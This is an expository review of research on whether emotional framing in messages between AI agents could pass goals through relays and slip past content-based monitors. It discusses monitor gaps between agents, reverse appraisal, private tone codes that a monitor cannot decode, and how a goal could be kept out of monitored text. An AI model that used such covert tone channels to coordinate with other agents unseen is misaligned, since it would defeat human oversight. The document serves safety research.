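# Emotional framing as a channel for passing goals between cooperating AI agents

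## Tone, goals and monitoring in systems of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts towards a goal over several steps, using tools, a memory or messages to other agents. Developers often run several agents together, and these agents exchange information in ordinary written language, which can make the same news sound calm, anxious or hostile. The hypothesis is that this emotional framing can pass a goal from one agent to another, and then to further agents, and that a person or program checking the messages for their content would miss it. The hypothesis matters for AI safety because people supervise agents partly by reading what they write.

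### How agents pass work on

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can run several sessions as a team. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes how one session acts as team lead, puts tasks on a shared list and starts other sessions as teammates. Each teammate has its own context window (the text a model can process at one time), claims tasks from the list and writes to the others directly. Each agent's mailbox is a file on disk, and the software discards any entry that is not in the right format. A person can read any teammate's transcript.

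OpenAI's toolkit for building agents instead passes the entire previous conversation to the agent that takes over a task, unless the developer sets a filter. Agents can also leave notes for later. For *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) built an experimental coding team of six agents that share a task queue and files, send each other private messages, and write to a memory file that remains after their context is erased.

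Agents often shorten what they pass to each other. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 scenarios in fields such as scheduling and medical administration, and varied the form of the handoff between a summary, a forwarded conversation, replayed memory and a report. They scored how well the handoff preserved the facts that the next agent needed and the phrases that limited how it could use them, such as "for the scheduler only". On a scale from 0 to 1, the limiting phrases scored about 0.80 in free summaries and about 0.57 under a cap of 25 words, while the facts stayed near 1. The study measured restrictions and hedges, not tone, but a summariser that keeps facts and drops qualifications may also drop mood, so a goal that depends on mood may not survive the handoff.

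Message formats don't handle tone separately. The minimal format in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has fields for the sender, receiver, message type (such as inform, request or propose) and content. Any emotion has to go in the free text of the content field, mixed in with the facts.

### What a content-based monitor reads

A monitor is any system that inspects agents' messages, actions or internal activity for signs of trouble. Content-based oversight is narrower. A filter, a classifier, another language model or a person checks what agents' messages state or request, looking for problems such as a forbidden request, a leaked secret or a plan that departs from the assigned task.

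In practice, nothing may be checking the messages between two agents. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* warns developers that input checks run only on the first agent in a chain and output checks only on the agent that produces the final output. Developers who want checks in between have to attach them to individual tools. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark of privacy leaks in groups of agents, found that across 4,979 recorded runs, an audit of the final output alone missed 41.7% of violations because they were in messages between agents or in memory. Developers can close that gap by monitoring more of the traffic, but the hypothesis about tone concerns a gap that would remain even if a monitor read every message.

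Some monitors use more than the text. The one in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) is applied to a group of agents discussing a decision over four rounds. It receives each public message and the model's internal activity as the model wrote it, but not the agents' private channel or starting instructions. Because a monitor like this may detect something the words leave out, it falls outside content-based oversight.

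### A delayed supplier, told in two tones

Affect is the emotional side of a text or a state, including emotion, mood and tone. Researchers usually describe it along two dimensions, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and arousal (how intense it is). *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) notes that people convey affect through tone, framing and choice of words. Emotional framing is wording that changes the affect of a message without changing its stated facts or requests.

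Suppose that a purchasing agent hands a problem to a scheduling agent. It might write:

> Supplier B has moved its delivery from 3 March to 10 March. We have parts in stock until 12 March. Please update the production schedule.

Or it might write:

> I'm really worried about this. Supplier B has moved its delivery from 3 March to 10 March, and we have enough parts to last until 12 March. Please, please update the production schedule.

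The two messages give the same dates, stock and request, but the anxious one has lower valence and higher arousal. It is also longer, and "I'm really worried" is a claim about the sender, so the match is imperfect. The scheduling agent could reasonably take the phrase as a hint that the purchasing agent has left something out. All experiments on emotional framing face this difficulty to some degree, because most emotional phrases carry some information.

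Some rewordings that look like changes of tone actually change the content. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), the handoff contained a restriction that should have stopped the next step. When the wording put a deadline ahead of the restriction, an auditing model found a loss in 28.3% of 120 cases, compared with none when the restriction was passed on unchanged. Turning an instruction to stop into a caveat changes what is being requested, so it does not count as emotional framing.

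The anxious message could change the scheduling agent's style, bias one of its choices, or give it a goal. Both versions contain an instruction to update the schedule, and an agent that only follows this instruction has taken nothing from the tone. If the agent writes its own report in a worried voice but draws up the same schedule as before, it has picked up a style. If it picks the more cautious of two possible schedules, the tone has biased one choice. A goal is an outcome that an agent works towards across different situations. An agent with the goal of making the firm less dependent on Supplier B would ask other suppliers for quotations when it placed orders, build up stock when it planned storage, and keep doing so after the March delivery had arrived.

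In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) make a version of this distinction testable inside a model. They define a goal as something the model commits to before it acts, can reach by different means in different settings, and sustains while it acts. They gave coding tasks to a model from the open-weight Qwen family and found 122 attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) whose output encodes the next sub-goal. When they copied that output from one program into another in a different programming language, the model used different code to carry out the same operation there in up to 96% of cases.

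Those goals cover a few lines of a program, so they are much narrower than a lasting policy towards a supplier. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly works out its goal from the task description in its context, rather than carrying the goal forward internally. If larger goals behave the same way, a goal that came from an anxious message in a relay would last only while that message, or something written under its influence, stayed in the context.

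### Three ways a tone could carry a goal

The scheduling agent might infer the purchasing agent's goal from the emotion in the purchasing agent's messages. Alarm at a delay suggests that the purchasing agent is trying to keep the production line running. The scheduling agent could then act on that goal even though no message mentioned it. Researchers call this kind of inference reverse appraisal.

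Tone could also change the receiver's behavior directly, without the receiver inferring anything about the sender. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) used prompts to assign emotions to buyer and seller agents, then had them negotiate over consumer products. Angry buyers closed 0.39% of deals and happy buyers 28.91%. Because the prompts assigned the emotions, the result does not show that an agent would pick up a mood from another agent's message. The angry buyers may also have had the same goal as the happy ones and pursued it badly. Even when a mood does produce a new goal, the sender may not share it. For example, a purchasing agent that was only trying to get the schedule updated might cause the scheduling agent to hoard stock.

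Two agents might also share a code in which a tone has an agreed meaning, so that worry about any supplier means "order less from them". The closest experiment used numbers instead of tones. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-4o agents play four standard two-player games and told them to communicate by sending ten numbers with no agreed meaning. They measured how random the sequences were using normalised entropy, where 1 is fully random. In single rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the decimal messages scored 0.394, while numbers that the same model produced without any communicative purpose scored 0.960. The messages clearly had structure, but this doesn't show that the agents shared a code, because two agents that keep repeating a favourite number would also score low. The messages also affected play unevenly. Cooperation barely changed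 in Snowdrift, and it fell in the Prisoner's Dilemma when a cooperative agent met a selfish one.

*Emergent Covert Signaling in Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026), a conceptual paper, separates four things that are often grouped together as covert signalling: steganography (hiding a message inside an innocent one), the formation of conventions, strategic ambiguity and deceptive coordination. It also proposes signs for detecting them, two of which are useful for studying tone. The first is that coordination breaks down when someone paraphrases the messages. Rewriting the anxious note in a calm voice would probably disrupt all three routes, so a breakdown would show that the tone mattered but not how. The second is that outsiders cannot understand a message that the participants understand. This helps distinguish a code from an inference, because any reader can see that a worried purchasing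 agent cares about the delivery, but only the participants know an arbitrary code. The paper describes the empirical baseline for covert signalling as "almost empty".

An agent's tone can lead the receiver to infer a goal, or change the receiver's own behaviour, without either agent intending it. The purchasing agent may write anxiously only because its training text contains many anxious messages about late deliveries, in which case a monitor looking for deliberate coordination would find none. A code also requires both agents to treat the tone in the same way, but they can settle on a convention through repetition without planning it. In all three cases, the tone reaches the receiver through messages it reads as it works. Subliminal learning instead happens through training, when a model acquires a trait from another model's output that never mentions the trait.

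### Four conditions, and the studies that come closest

The full claim is true only if four conditions all hold. First, the tone must change the receiver's behaviour, which an experimenter can establish only by comparing messages matched for content. Second, the change must amount to a particular goal, visible in tasks unlike the one in which the tone appeared. Third, the goal must survive relays. A relay, or hop, is one passage of a message or influence from one agent to the next. Fourth, a content-based monitor that reads the messages must fail to detect the goal. As of December 2026, no known published study tests all four conditions together.

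The closest study is *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026). It used 32 cases from Taiwan's 2025 campaigns to recall elected officials, and chains of three agents judged whether each official should be recalled. Every agent read the same official evidence, gave a stance between −1 (against recall) and +1 (for it), and passed the stance on with a confidence score and a written reason. In one condition the first agent also read ten real comments from the social network Threads, most of them in favour of recall. Its stance shifted by +0.171, the second agent's by +0.105 and the third's by +0.078, so more than half of the shift had disappeared by the third agent. Most of the influence passed through the written reason. When the agents forwarded only the stance and the confidence score, the average downstream shift fell from +0.097 to +0.021.

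Hsu and colleagues then asked another model to check whether the exposed agents' reasons repeated claims from the comments. Only 4.9% of the reasons did, and the agents behind the other 95.1% still moved by +0.147. Those reasons were more negative in tone than those of agents that hadn't seen the comments. Hsu and colleagues conclude that the comments worked through tone rather than argument, which seems to me a stronger claim than the data support.

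The comments contained arguments as well as feelings, and an argument can sway a model that never repeats it. An agent persuaded that an official should be removed may also write more negatively for that reason alone. Better evidence for an effect of tone comes from a comparison in which ten extreme comments moved the first agent by +0.205 and ten mild ones by +0.104, although comments with an extreme tone may also make more extreme claims. The agents passed an opinion on one question down the chain, which is closer to a biased choice than to a goal. They also stated that opinion openly, so an auditor who knew the chain's usual verdict could have seen the shift but not traced it to the comments.

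One agent's mood can carry over to later agents through a summary. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 200 pairs of simulated online discussions in which the first agent to reply was either hostile or constructive. Later agents saw a running summary and the message they were answering. Every summary passed a standard toxicity classifier, yet later messages averaged 0.141 on its scale after a hostile start and 0.001 after a constructive one. When the later agents saw only the summary, a gap of 0.097 remained. The hostile tone passed through the summaries undetected, but it carried no goal, and the result applies to only one kind of filter. One of the paper's example summaries includes the phrase "the discussion has become heated", which contains no insult for a toxicity classifier to detect, though a human reader would learn a good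 deal from it. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) also studies the spread of mood, in a simulated crowd, and leaves open whether a goal could spread with it.

Goals do spread between agents when the agents state them in messages. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a team of coding agents and, in one agent's starting instructions, gave it a cause, such as the welfare of whales, and the task of winning the others over by direct message. In one run, many of the other agents soon took up the cause and began a whale conservation project. Causes spread much less when the first agent could reach only one colleague, which then had to persuade the rest. The messages were emotional, but they also mentioned whales, so any monitor that read them could have identified the subject.

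## What an emotional expression can reveal about a goal

A scheduling agent can infer a purchasing agent's goal from its worried tone only if the tone depends on that goal. Appraisal theory, one of the main psychological theories of emotion, holds that people's emotions do depend on their goals, because an emotion arises when someone judges an event against their goals and concerns, usually quickly and without noticing. Bonard and Cortal (2024), in *Improving Language Models for Emotion Analysis*, illustrate this with a mouse in a kitchen. Sam sees the mouse as a threat and is afraid, while Maria sees it as an intruder and is angry.

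Appraisal theorists break this judgement into parts, such as whether the event helps or hinders a goal, who caused it, how urgent it is and whether the person can cope with it. People feel both anger and regret when an event hinders a goal, but they blame someone else when angry and themselves when regretful.

### Working backwards from emotion to goal

De Melo, Carnevale and colleagues (2014), in *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making*, describe appraisal as a function that takes an event and a person's mental state and gives an emotion. An observer who knows the event and sees the emotion can work backwards to the mental state, which they call reverse appraisal. Bayes' rule puts this in a formula:

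P(goal | emotion, event) ∝ P(emotion | event, goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, or how likely the observer thought the goal was beforehand. P(emotion | event, goal) is how likely someone with that goal is to show this emotion after this event. The observer multiplies the two for each possible goal, then divides each product by their total so the results add up to 1. The formula assumes that the event alone gives no hint of the goal.

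Suppose an agent reports, in a frustrated tone, that a deal has slipped by a week. The receiver initially thinks the sender is equally likely to want the deal closed or dropped. A sender that wants it closed would sound frustrated with probability 0.7, and one that wants it dropped with probability 0.2. Given the frustration, the probability that the sender wants the deal closed is (0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), or about 0.78. This result depends heavily on the prior. If the receiver had started at 0.1 instead of 0.5, the same frustration would raise the probability to only 0.28.

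A frustrated tone reveals little about the sender's goal unless the receiver knows what the frustration is about. Suppose the receiver doesn't know whether the deal slipped, which would frustrate a sender that wanted it, or moved forward, which would frustrate a sender that wanted it dropped. If the two events are equally likely, and the probabilities of frustration under the two goals are swapped from one event to the other, frustration has a probability of 0.45 under either goal. The receiver is then left with a 50% chance that the sender wants the deal. If the probability of a delay is 60%, that chance rises only to about 56%.

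An emotional reaction can fit several goals even when its cause is known. *What Do You Care About* (Luo, Dastani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that sees its user get upset at dropping a cup of coffee but can't tell whether the user cares about the cup or the coffee. If the user later drops an empty cup and isn't upset, the robot can rule out the cup. Similarly, frustration at a late deal might come from wanting the deal or from wanting any task finished on time. One message would rarely settle which, but agents that work together for weeks can compare reactions to many events.

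The inference also requires the sender's tone to vary with its goal. If a developer has told an agent to sound cheerful in every message, cheerfulness is equally likely under every goal, so the receiver learns nothing about the goal from it.

### What people infer from a partner's reactions

De Melo and colleagues tested reverse appraisal in people with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In their first experiment, 40 people played 25 rounds against a computer character. The character defected first and then copied the participant's previous move. For some participants, it showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting them. For the others, the two expressions were swapped. Participants cooperated in 44.6% of rounds with the first version and 23.8% with the second, although both versions used the same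 strategy.

The sample was small, but a later experiment with 1,256 people supports the result. Each participant imagined one outcome of the game, watched a video of Ethan's reaction and rated how likely Ethan was to cooperate next. Ethan's emotion made no significant difference to the ratings when they were averaged over the four possible outcomes. Its effect depended on the outcome, as in the deal example, where a receiver that didn't know what had happened could learn nothing from the frustration.

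Another of the experiments is closer to the case of agents that exchange text. De Melo and colleagues replaced Ethan's facial expressions with typed sentences, such as "I do not like this outcome and I blame myself for it" for regret. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who had just been exploited rated the chance of future cooperation at 3.21 if Ethan did not react, 4.63 if he looked regretful and 5.02 if he typed the sentence. The sentence worked at least as well as the face, which suggests that people were using the information in the expression. But the sentence states the appraisal outright, where a monitor that reads for content would see it, so the experiment doesn't show that tone in text has the same effect.

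Ethan's expressions of joy after exploiting participants had no effect, whether he smiled or typed them. De Melo and colleagues suggest that participants may already have learned all they needed to know about Ethan from the exploitation. An agent's tone would be similarly redundant wherever its actions already revealed its goal.

These results fit the broader account in *An Interpersonal Approach to Emotion in Social Decision Making* (van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead, 2010), which treats emotions as social information. Observers learn from an emotion how the other person regards the situation. People facing an angry negotiator, for example, tend to concede because they infer that the negotiator is aiming high. Psychologists distinguish this inferential route from an affective one, in which the observer catches the emotion and it changes their decision. De Melo and colleagues favour the inferential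 explanation of their own results because participants' beliefs about Ethan's appraisals statistically accounted for much of the effect. However, they did not measure what participants themselves felt, and they acknowledge that a game with clear rules and payoffs may have encouraged inference.

Knowing what a partner wants is also different from wanting it. *The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotion* (Angelika-Nikita, de Melo and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to showing that people can adopt a partner's goal. It reanalyses a 20-round version of the game in which people reported their feelings after each round. Their feelings depended far more on the partner's expressions than on its actions. People took more pleasure in cooperating with a partner that showed cooperative expressions, even if it exploited them. Angelika-Nikita and colleagues conclude that people internalise the values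 a partner expresses. If so, the players picked up something like a goal from emotional expressions, although their choices still depended strongly on what the partner had done.

Several research groups have built working models on this formula. *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions* (Terada, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the Prisoner's Dilemma and represents the unknown goal as an angle, θ. A player weights its own payoff by cos θ and the other player's by sin θ, so 0° is pure self-interest and 45° gives both payoffs equal weight. After each round, the model updates its estimate of θ from the partner's move and expression. In one game, its estimate for a generous partner with a bad reputation rose from 0° to 41° over 20 rounds.

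Terada and colleagues compared the model with the judgements of 711 people who had played against partners like these. Its estimates of θ correlated with people's ratings of the partner's reputation at r = 0.36, and its predictions of cooperation correlated with people's expectations at r = 0.42. These moderate correlations account for about 13% and 18% of the variation, and part of the fit comes from the partner's moves. Cooperative expressions also made the model's estimate of an exploitative partner more prosocial than the partner's moves alone would suggest, so a receiver that reasons this way can infer a goal that the sender doesn't have.

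### Tests of language models

In *What's Next in Affective Modeling?* (2023), Yongsatianchot, Theill-Madsen and Marsella tested whether GPT-4 could infer a person's goal from an event and the person's emotional reaction. They told it what had happened in a match and how a spectator called Robert felt, then asked which team Robert supported. GPT-4 answered all 22 football questions correctly, but got eight of 30 wrong for Quidditch, the fictional sport from the Harry Potter books. Four times it answered that Robert could support either team when a player was about to score, and four times it misjudged a catch that ended the game but left the catcher's team behind. When the researchers had it recall how many points the decisive catch was worth and revise its answers, it corrected them all. The mistakes about the catch came from a poor grasp of the event, which is needed along with the emotion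 to infer the goal.

A year later, *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) reported a larger test, which compared three models with 567 people on 1,280 questions about short stories. In one story, a local state college accepts Amy and a private college rejects her. Amy had thought she could influence the decision, and she is joyful. The task is to infer which of the two colleges she wanted, so guessing would give 50% agreement. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority on 71.1% of such goal questions when it answered at once and 88.6% when it reasoned step by step. Individual people agreed with the majority 86.1% of the time.

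The models in these two studies are now old, so the scores are best read as a minimum for what models can do. But the tasks were easier than the one an agent would face, because the stories named the emotion and left only about two goals to choose from. Bonard and Cortal, following the linguist Raphaël Micheli, distinguish emotions that a text labels ("I am happy"), displays (through exclamations, for example) or suggests by describing a situation. The purchasing agent's "I'm really worried" is a label and its "Please, please" is a display. An agent reading a display has to identify the emotion before inferring anything from it, and it has no list of goals to choose from.

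Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, told OpenAI's o3-mini and three small open-weight models how a character in a Prisoner's Dilemma story felt, then asked what had happened and how the character saw it. The models tended to match anger, disappointment and regret to the same outcome, in which the character had cooperated and the other player had not. All four linked joy with an event that served the character's goals, but they were unreliable about whom the character blamed. If agents read each other this way, a sender's tone would convey whether it was pleased with an event much better than it conveyed which negative emotion it was expressing.

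Larger models did better in *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026), though on the forward task. The study collected 1,000 accounts of emotional events from people who also rated how they had appraised the event on 22 scales. Six models and a group of human observers then read the accounts and tried to reproduce the ratings. The average error was 0.357 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.365 for GPT-5.2 and 0.389 for the observers. Like the small models, the larger ones had the most trouble judging who was responsible, how much control the person had and how certain things were.

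Sun and colleagues also gave the models the explanations that the models themselves had written of what the narrator had been thinking. This made their predictions of negative emotions worse, and GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.630 to 0.527. Step-by-step reasoning had helped in the study by Gandhi and colleagues, but those stories were short and stated most of the relevant facts. The accounts in *CAREBench* came from real life, and the models' explanations tended to exaggerate the emotions.

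Models can also misread an expression that hides a feeling. In an example from *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (2026), a woman laughs loudly at a joke about a television show she despises. GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL, a model that can process images, interpreted the laughter as amusement. They recognised her disdain only when the researchers gave them notes on how she had appraised the situation.

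On this evidence, a current model could probably infer a colleague's goal from a known event and a clearly stated emotion about as well as a person could. None of these studies used messages between agents, and only the two oldest tested whether goals could be inferred.

### How much a tone can carry through a relay

Claude Shannon's information theory can be used to measure how much a tone reveals. Kerr and Scharp (2020) apply it to emotions in *The Information in Emotion Communication*, treating a felt emotion as a message and the behaviour that expresses it as a signal. They need only the probability that each emotion occurs and the probability that a receiver misidentifies it.

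The central quantity is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a goal G and a tone T, it is

I(G; T) = H(G) − H(G | T)

where H is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. Two equally likely goals have an entropy of 1 bit, so a tone that always gave the goal away would carry 1 bit. In the deal example, the presence or absence of frustration carries about 0.19 bits when the receiver knows that the deal has slipped. It carries none when a delay and a step forward are equally likely and the receiver doesn't know which occurred.

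If each agent in a chain learns about the original goal only from the agent before it, no later agent can have more information about the goal than an earlier one had. This is the data-processing inequality. How fast the information disappears depends on how often agents misread each other.

Suppose a message has one of two equally likely tones, frustrated or calm, and each agent misreads the tone 10% of the time and passes on what it read. After two hops, the tone is right if both agents read it correctly (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or if the second error cancels the first (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), for a total chance of 82%. In general, the chance that the tone is right after n hops is (1 + 0.8ⁿ) / 2.

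| Hops | Tone still correct | Information about the original tone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 2 | 82% | 0.32 bits |
| 3 | 76% | 0.20 bits |
| 4 | 70% | 0.12 bits |
| 5 | 66% | 0.08 bits |

A 10% error rate removes almost half of the original bit at the first hop. After the fifth hop, the last agent is right two times in three, compared with half the time by guessing.

These figures are for recovering the tone. The goal is harder to recover because the tone is only a clue to it. With the probabilities from the deal example, an agent that reads frustration after five hops should put the chance that the original sender wants the deal closed at about 58%, compared with 78% for someone who saw the first message. Real agents don't misread each other at a constant rate, and measured losses in chains of agents vary with what the agents pass on.

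Repetition can slow the loss. If the sender showed the same tone in three messages and each receiver took the majority reading, the error at each hop would fall from 10% to 2.8%, and the tone would be right 87% of the time after five hops. This works only if the errors are independent, which they aren't when an agent mistakes brevity for annoyance in all three messages.

An agent could also stop the loss by stating its conclusion in words. If the first receiver writes "they want this deal closed", later agents can copy the sentence with hardly any errors, although they will also copy the receiver's mistake if it guessed wrong. But a monitor can then read the goal in the message. This creates a trade-off between passing an inferred goal intact through many relays and keeping it out of the text.

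The data-processing inequality limits how much later agents in a chain can know about the first agent's goal. It doesn't limit how strongly they act, so mild worry from the first agent could still lead to drastic action later in the chain.

### Whether a monitor could make the same inference

In reverse appraisal, the receiver infers the sender's goal from the message, the event and general knowledge of how senders react. None of these is secret, and a monitor that has all three can arrive at the same 78%. A goal that one agent can infer from another's frustration is therefore not hidden in any strong sense. The language models in these studies make such inferences well enough to suggest that a capable monitor could make many of them too.

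In practice, the monitor may not have the same context as the receiver. A filter that checks one message at a time may detect the frustration but have no record of the delay, which the receiver read about in a shared file an hour earlier. Without that information, the monitor is back near 50%. The monitor may also be a smaller and cheaper model than the agents it checks, or developers may have instructed it to look only for forbidden requests and leaked data. Developers could correct each of these problems by giving the monitor more history, using a better model or broadening its instructions.

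More context would not remove the problem of weak evidence. Suppose that only 1% of senders have a forbidden goal, with the same probabilities of frustration as before. A frustrated message then raises the chance of the forbidden goal to about 3.4%, and a monitor that raised an alarm at every such message would be wrong more than 96% of the time. A receiver that started from the same prior would reach the same estimate. But if it had worked with the sender for months and started at 50%, the same message would raise its estimate to 78%, and the monitor would need that history to reach the same conclusion.

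This argument would not apply to a private code. Bonard and Cortal contrast two ways of understanding a message. In the detective analysis, a reader infers the meaning from context and from how people usually behave, as in reverse appraisal. In the dictionary analysis, the sender and receiver already share a fixed code that pairs signals with meanings, as in Morse code.

Suppose two agents share a code in which one tone means "close the deal" and the other means "drop it", and either pairing of tones with goals is equally likely. The tone gives the receiver, which knows the pairing, a full bit of information about the goal. A monitor that doesn't know the pairing learns nothing from the tone, however much it knows about dealmaking, because both tones are equally likely under either goal.

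The agents would first have to share a pairing of tones with goals. Keeping that pairing would expose them, because a monitor that also watched their actions could compare their tones with what they did later. With only two tones and a fixed pairing, a single deal in which the sender's goal became clear would reveal the code. Two copies of the same model might share a pairing without agreeing on one, because they had learned the same odd associations in training, but a monitor built from a third copy could then share it too.

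## Experiments that add emotional text to one agent's prompt

An emotional message could change what an agent does even if the agent infers nothing about the sender. Researchers have mostly tested this on one model at a time, using a technique called affective or emotional prompting. They keep the task the same but put emotional text before it in some runs and neutral text or nothing in others, then compare the model's answers or choices. The added text comes from the experimenters or the model itself, not from another agent.

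Few of these experiments change only the tone of the prompt, as emotional framing in the strict sense requires. If the comparison runs have no added text, a difference in results might come from the extra words rather than their emotion. Adding a neutral passage of similar length to those runs solves that problem, but the two passages usually differ in topic as well as tone, as when one describes a car crash and the other a parliament.

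### EmotionPrompt and the first anxiety study

*Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes EmotionPrompt, the best-known early method, which adds encouraging or pressing sentences, such as "This is very important to my career", to the ends of prompts. Li, Wang and colleagues wrote 11 of these sentences and tested six models on 45 tasks. They reported relative improvements of 8% on one set of tasks and 115% on a harder set.

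Much of the improvement depends on choosing the best sentence. On the easier set, in prompts without worked examples, the models' mean score was 51.65 with the original prompts, 51.98 when Li and colleagues averaged over all 11 sentences, and 55.24 when they counted only the best sentence for each task. Picking the highest of 11 scores would raise the result even if none of the sentences had any effect. If each sentence's score varied at random with a standard deviation of two points, the highest of 11 would average about 3.2 points above their mean, which is roughly the gap between 51.98 and 55.24.

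In a much larger test, *Sticks and Stones*, Joshi, Sharma and colleagues found no benefit from emotional framing. They ran 28,000 trials on five frontier models from 2026, using positive, negative and neutral versions of the same reasoning questions. The models answered 88.9% of the neutral versions correctly. Their accuracy on the positive and negative versions differed by 0.04 percentage points, and the confidence interval ruled out a difference of more than about half a point. Accuracy on both was 1.3 to 1.4 points lower than on the neutral versions, but this was not significant after a correction for multiple tests. A later check with unemotional filler suggested that any irrelevant sentence distracts the models slightly.

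In the other early study, *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) reported that anxiety-inducing text made GPT-3.5 explore more in a decision task and give more prejudiced answers than it gave after happy text. They later revised the paper as *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, starting with twelve models and keeping the six that answered an anxiety questionnaire consistently.

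Each of these models read a passage of about 100 words that either described something that causes anxiety or stated a fact. It then answered questions that the text gave no basis for answering, such as whether a grandson or his grandfather was uncomfortable using a phone. Coda-Forno and colleagues counted an answer as biased if the model picked either person. Compared with no passage, the anxious passages and the neutral, factual ones both made biased answers more likely, by about the same amount. In a regression that also included the models' anxiety scores, each kind of passage roughly doubled the odds of a biased answer. Higher anxiety scores also predicted slightly more bias, so the emotion may have had some additional effect. Without the neutral passages for comparison, the whole increase would have looked like an effect of anxiety.

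### Changing the tone of a question

Experiments on politeness usually keep the question the same and change only an opening phrase, so they come closer to emotional framing. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) wrote each of 50 questions in five tones. GPT-4o answered 80.8% correctly when the prompts were very polite and 84.8% when they were very rude, a difference equivalent to two of the 50 questions.

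Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, tested opening phrases from that study on three models with 1,446 questions. The rude version, which began "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?", mostly lowered accuracy slightly. Of 54 comparisons between tones within single subjects, four were statistically significant, all in philosophy or law, and the largest difference was 3.22 percentage points. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no significant differences. Chance alone would produce about three significant results in 54. When the researchers pooled the questions into sciences and humanities, every difference was below two points.

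*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* put one sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before each question, written so as not to alter the question. On school mathematics problems, a DeepSeek model scored 94.97% without the sentence and between 94.62% and 95.42% with it. Paraphrasing the question lowered its score more, to between 88.36% and 93.47%. On medical questions, making the emotion stronger by replacing "I am afraid" with "I am extremely afraid" made little difference. The effects varied most on questions about social situations, where the same emotion could raise one model's score and lower another's.

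Accuracy may be a poor measure of how tone affects a model's answers. A question with one right answer leaves little room for a model's preferences to affect its answer, and small gains and losses can cancel out in an average. *Emotional Framing as a Control Channel* compared neutral, supportive and threatening prompts that contained the same facts, using grading criteria that included depth and creativity as well as accuracy. Neutral prompts were generally the most reliable, while supportive ones made the results more variable.

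*The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (Patel and Liang, 2026) also measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Positive wording made the models more accurate and less toxic but more sycophantic. The gain in accuracy conflicts with the results of the much larger test by Joshi and colleagues. The rise in sycophancy is more relevant to passing goals between agents, because sycophancy could affect an agent's behaviour in many tasks. But it would make the agent more responsive to whoever was asking, which is different from giving it the sender's goal.

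### Shopping after a traumatic story

The largest reported effect on an agent's actions comes from an experiment in a simulated supermarket. Ziv Ben-Zion, Zohar Elyoseph, Tobias Spiller and Teddy Lazebnik described it in *Inducing state anxiety in LLM agents reproduces human-like biases in consumer decision-making* (*npj Artificial Intelligence*, June 2026). SmarterArticles' essay *One Sad Paragraph* (2026) describes the study's method and results.

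Ben-Zion and colleagues used ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as shopping agents. Each agent had to fill a grocery basket from a simulated Walmart catalogue on a budget of $27, $54 or $108. Before shopping, it read one of five traumatic stories, about a car accident, an armed ambush, a natural disaster, a physical attack or military combat. The researchers ran every combination of model, budget and story 50 times, or 2,250 runs in all, and added 450 control runs with neutral passages. They scored each basket from 0 to 1 for healthiness, using a measure adapted from British and European nutrition labels. The researchers did not tell the agents about the score.

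After the traumatic stories, the mean score fell by 0.105. The fall ranged from 0.081 for the physical attack to 0.126 for the ambush, while neutral passages changed the score by about 0.007. Effect sizes ranged from 1.07 to 2.05 standard deviations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the largest average effect, at 2.02, followed by Gemini 2.5 at 1.56 and ChatGPT-5 at 1.34. Scores fell in all three models, and the result remained significant in every condition after correction for multiple tests.

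The effect was very consistent, but the baskets changed less drastically than the effect sizes might suggest. The underlying change was about a tenth of the scale. Dividing it by the effect sizes gives a standard deviation of roughly 0.05 to 0.1, so repeated runs must have produced similar baskets. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large, but that convention comes from experiments on people, who differ a good deal from one another.

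The neutral controls rule out the possibility that any added passage would have had the same effect. They don't show whether the change came from the emotion or the subject matter, because all five traumatic stories involve danger, while the neutral ones cover topics such as a two-chamber legislature or a calm morning walk. An agent may also associate violent events with stress, and stress with comfort food, because people do. Ben-Zion and colleagues note that the shift resembles the effects of stress on human decisions, but they don't treat it as evidence that the models felt anything.

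The result is a consistent bias in one kind of choice. To show that the agents had acquired a goal, such as seeking comfort, an experimenter would have to give them different tasks after the same story. If they also chose quieter hotels or turned down demanding meetings, that would suggest they were seeking comfort rather than only associating trauma with snacks.

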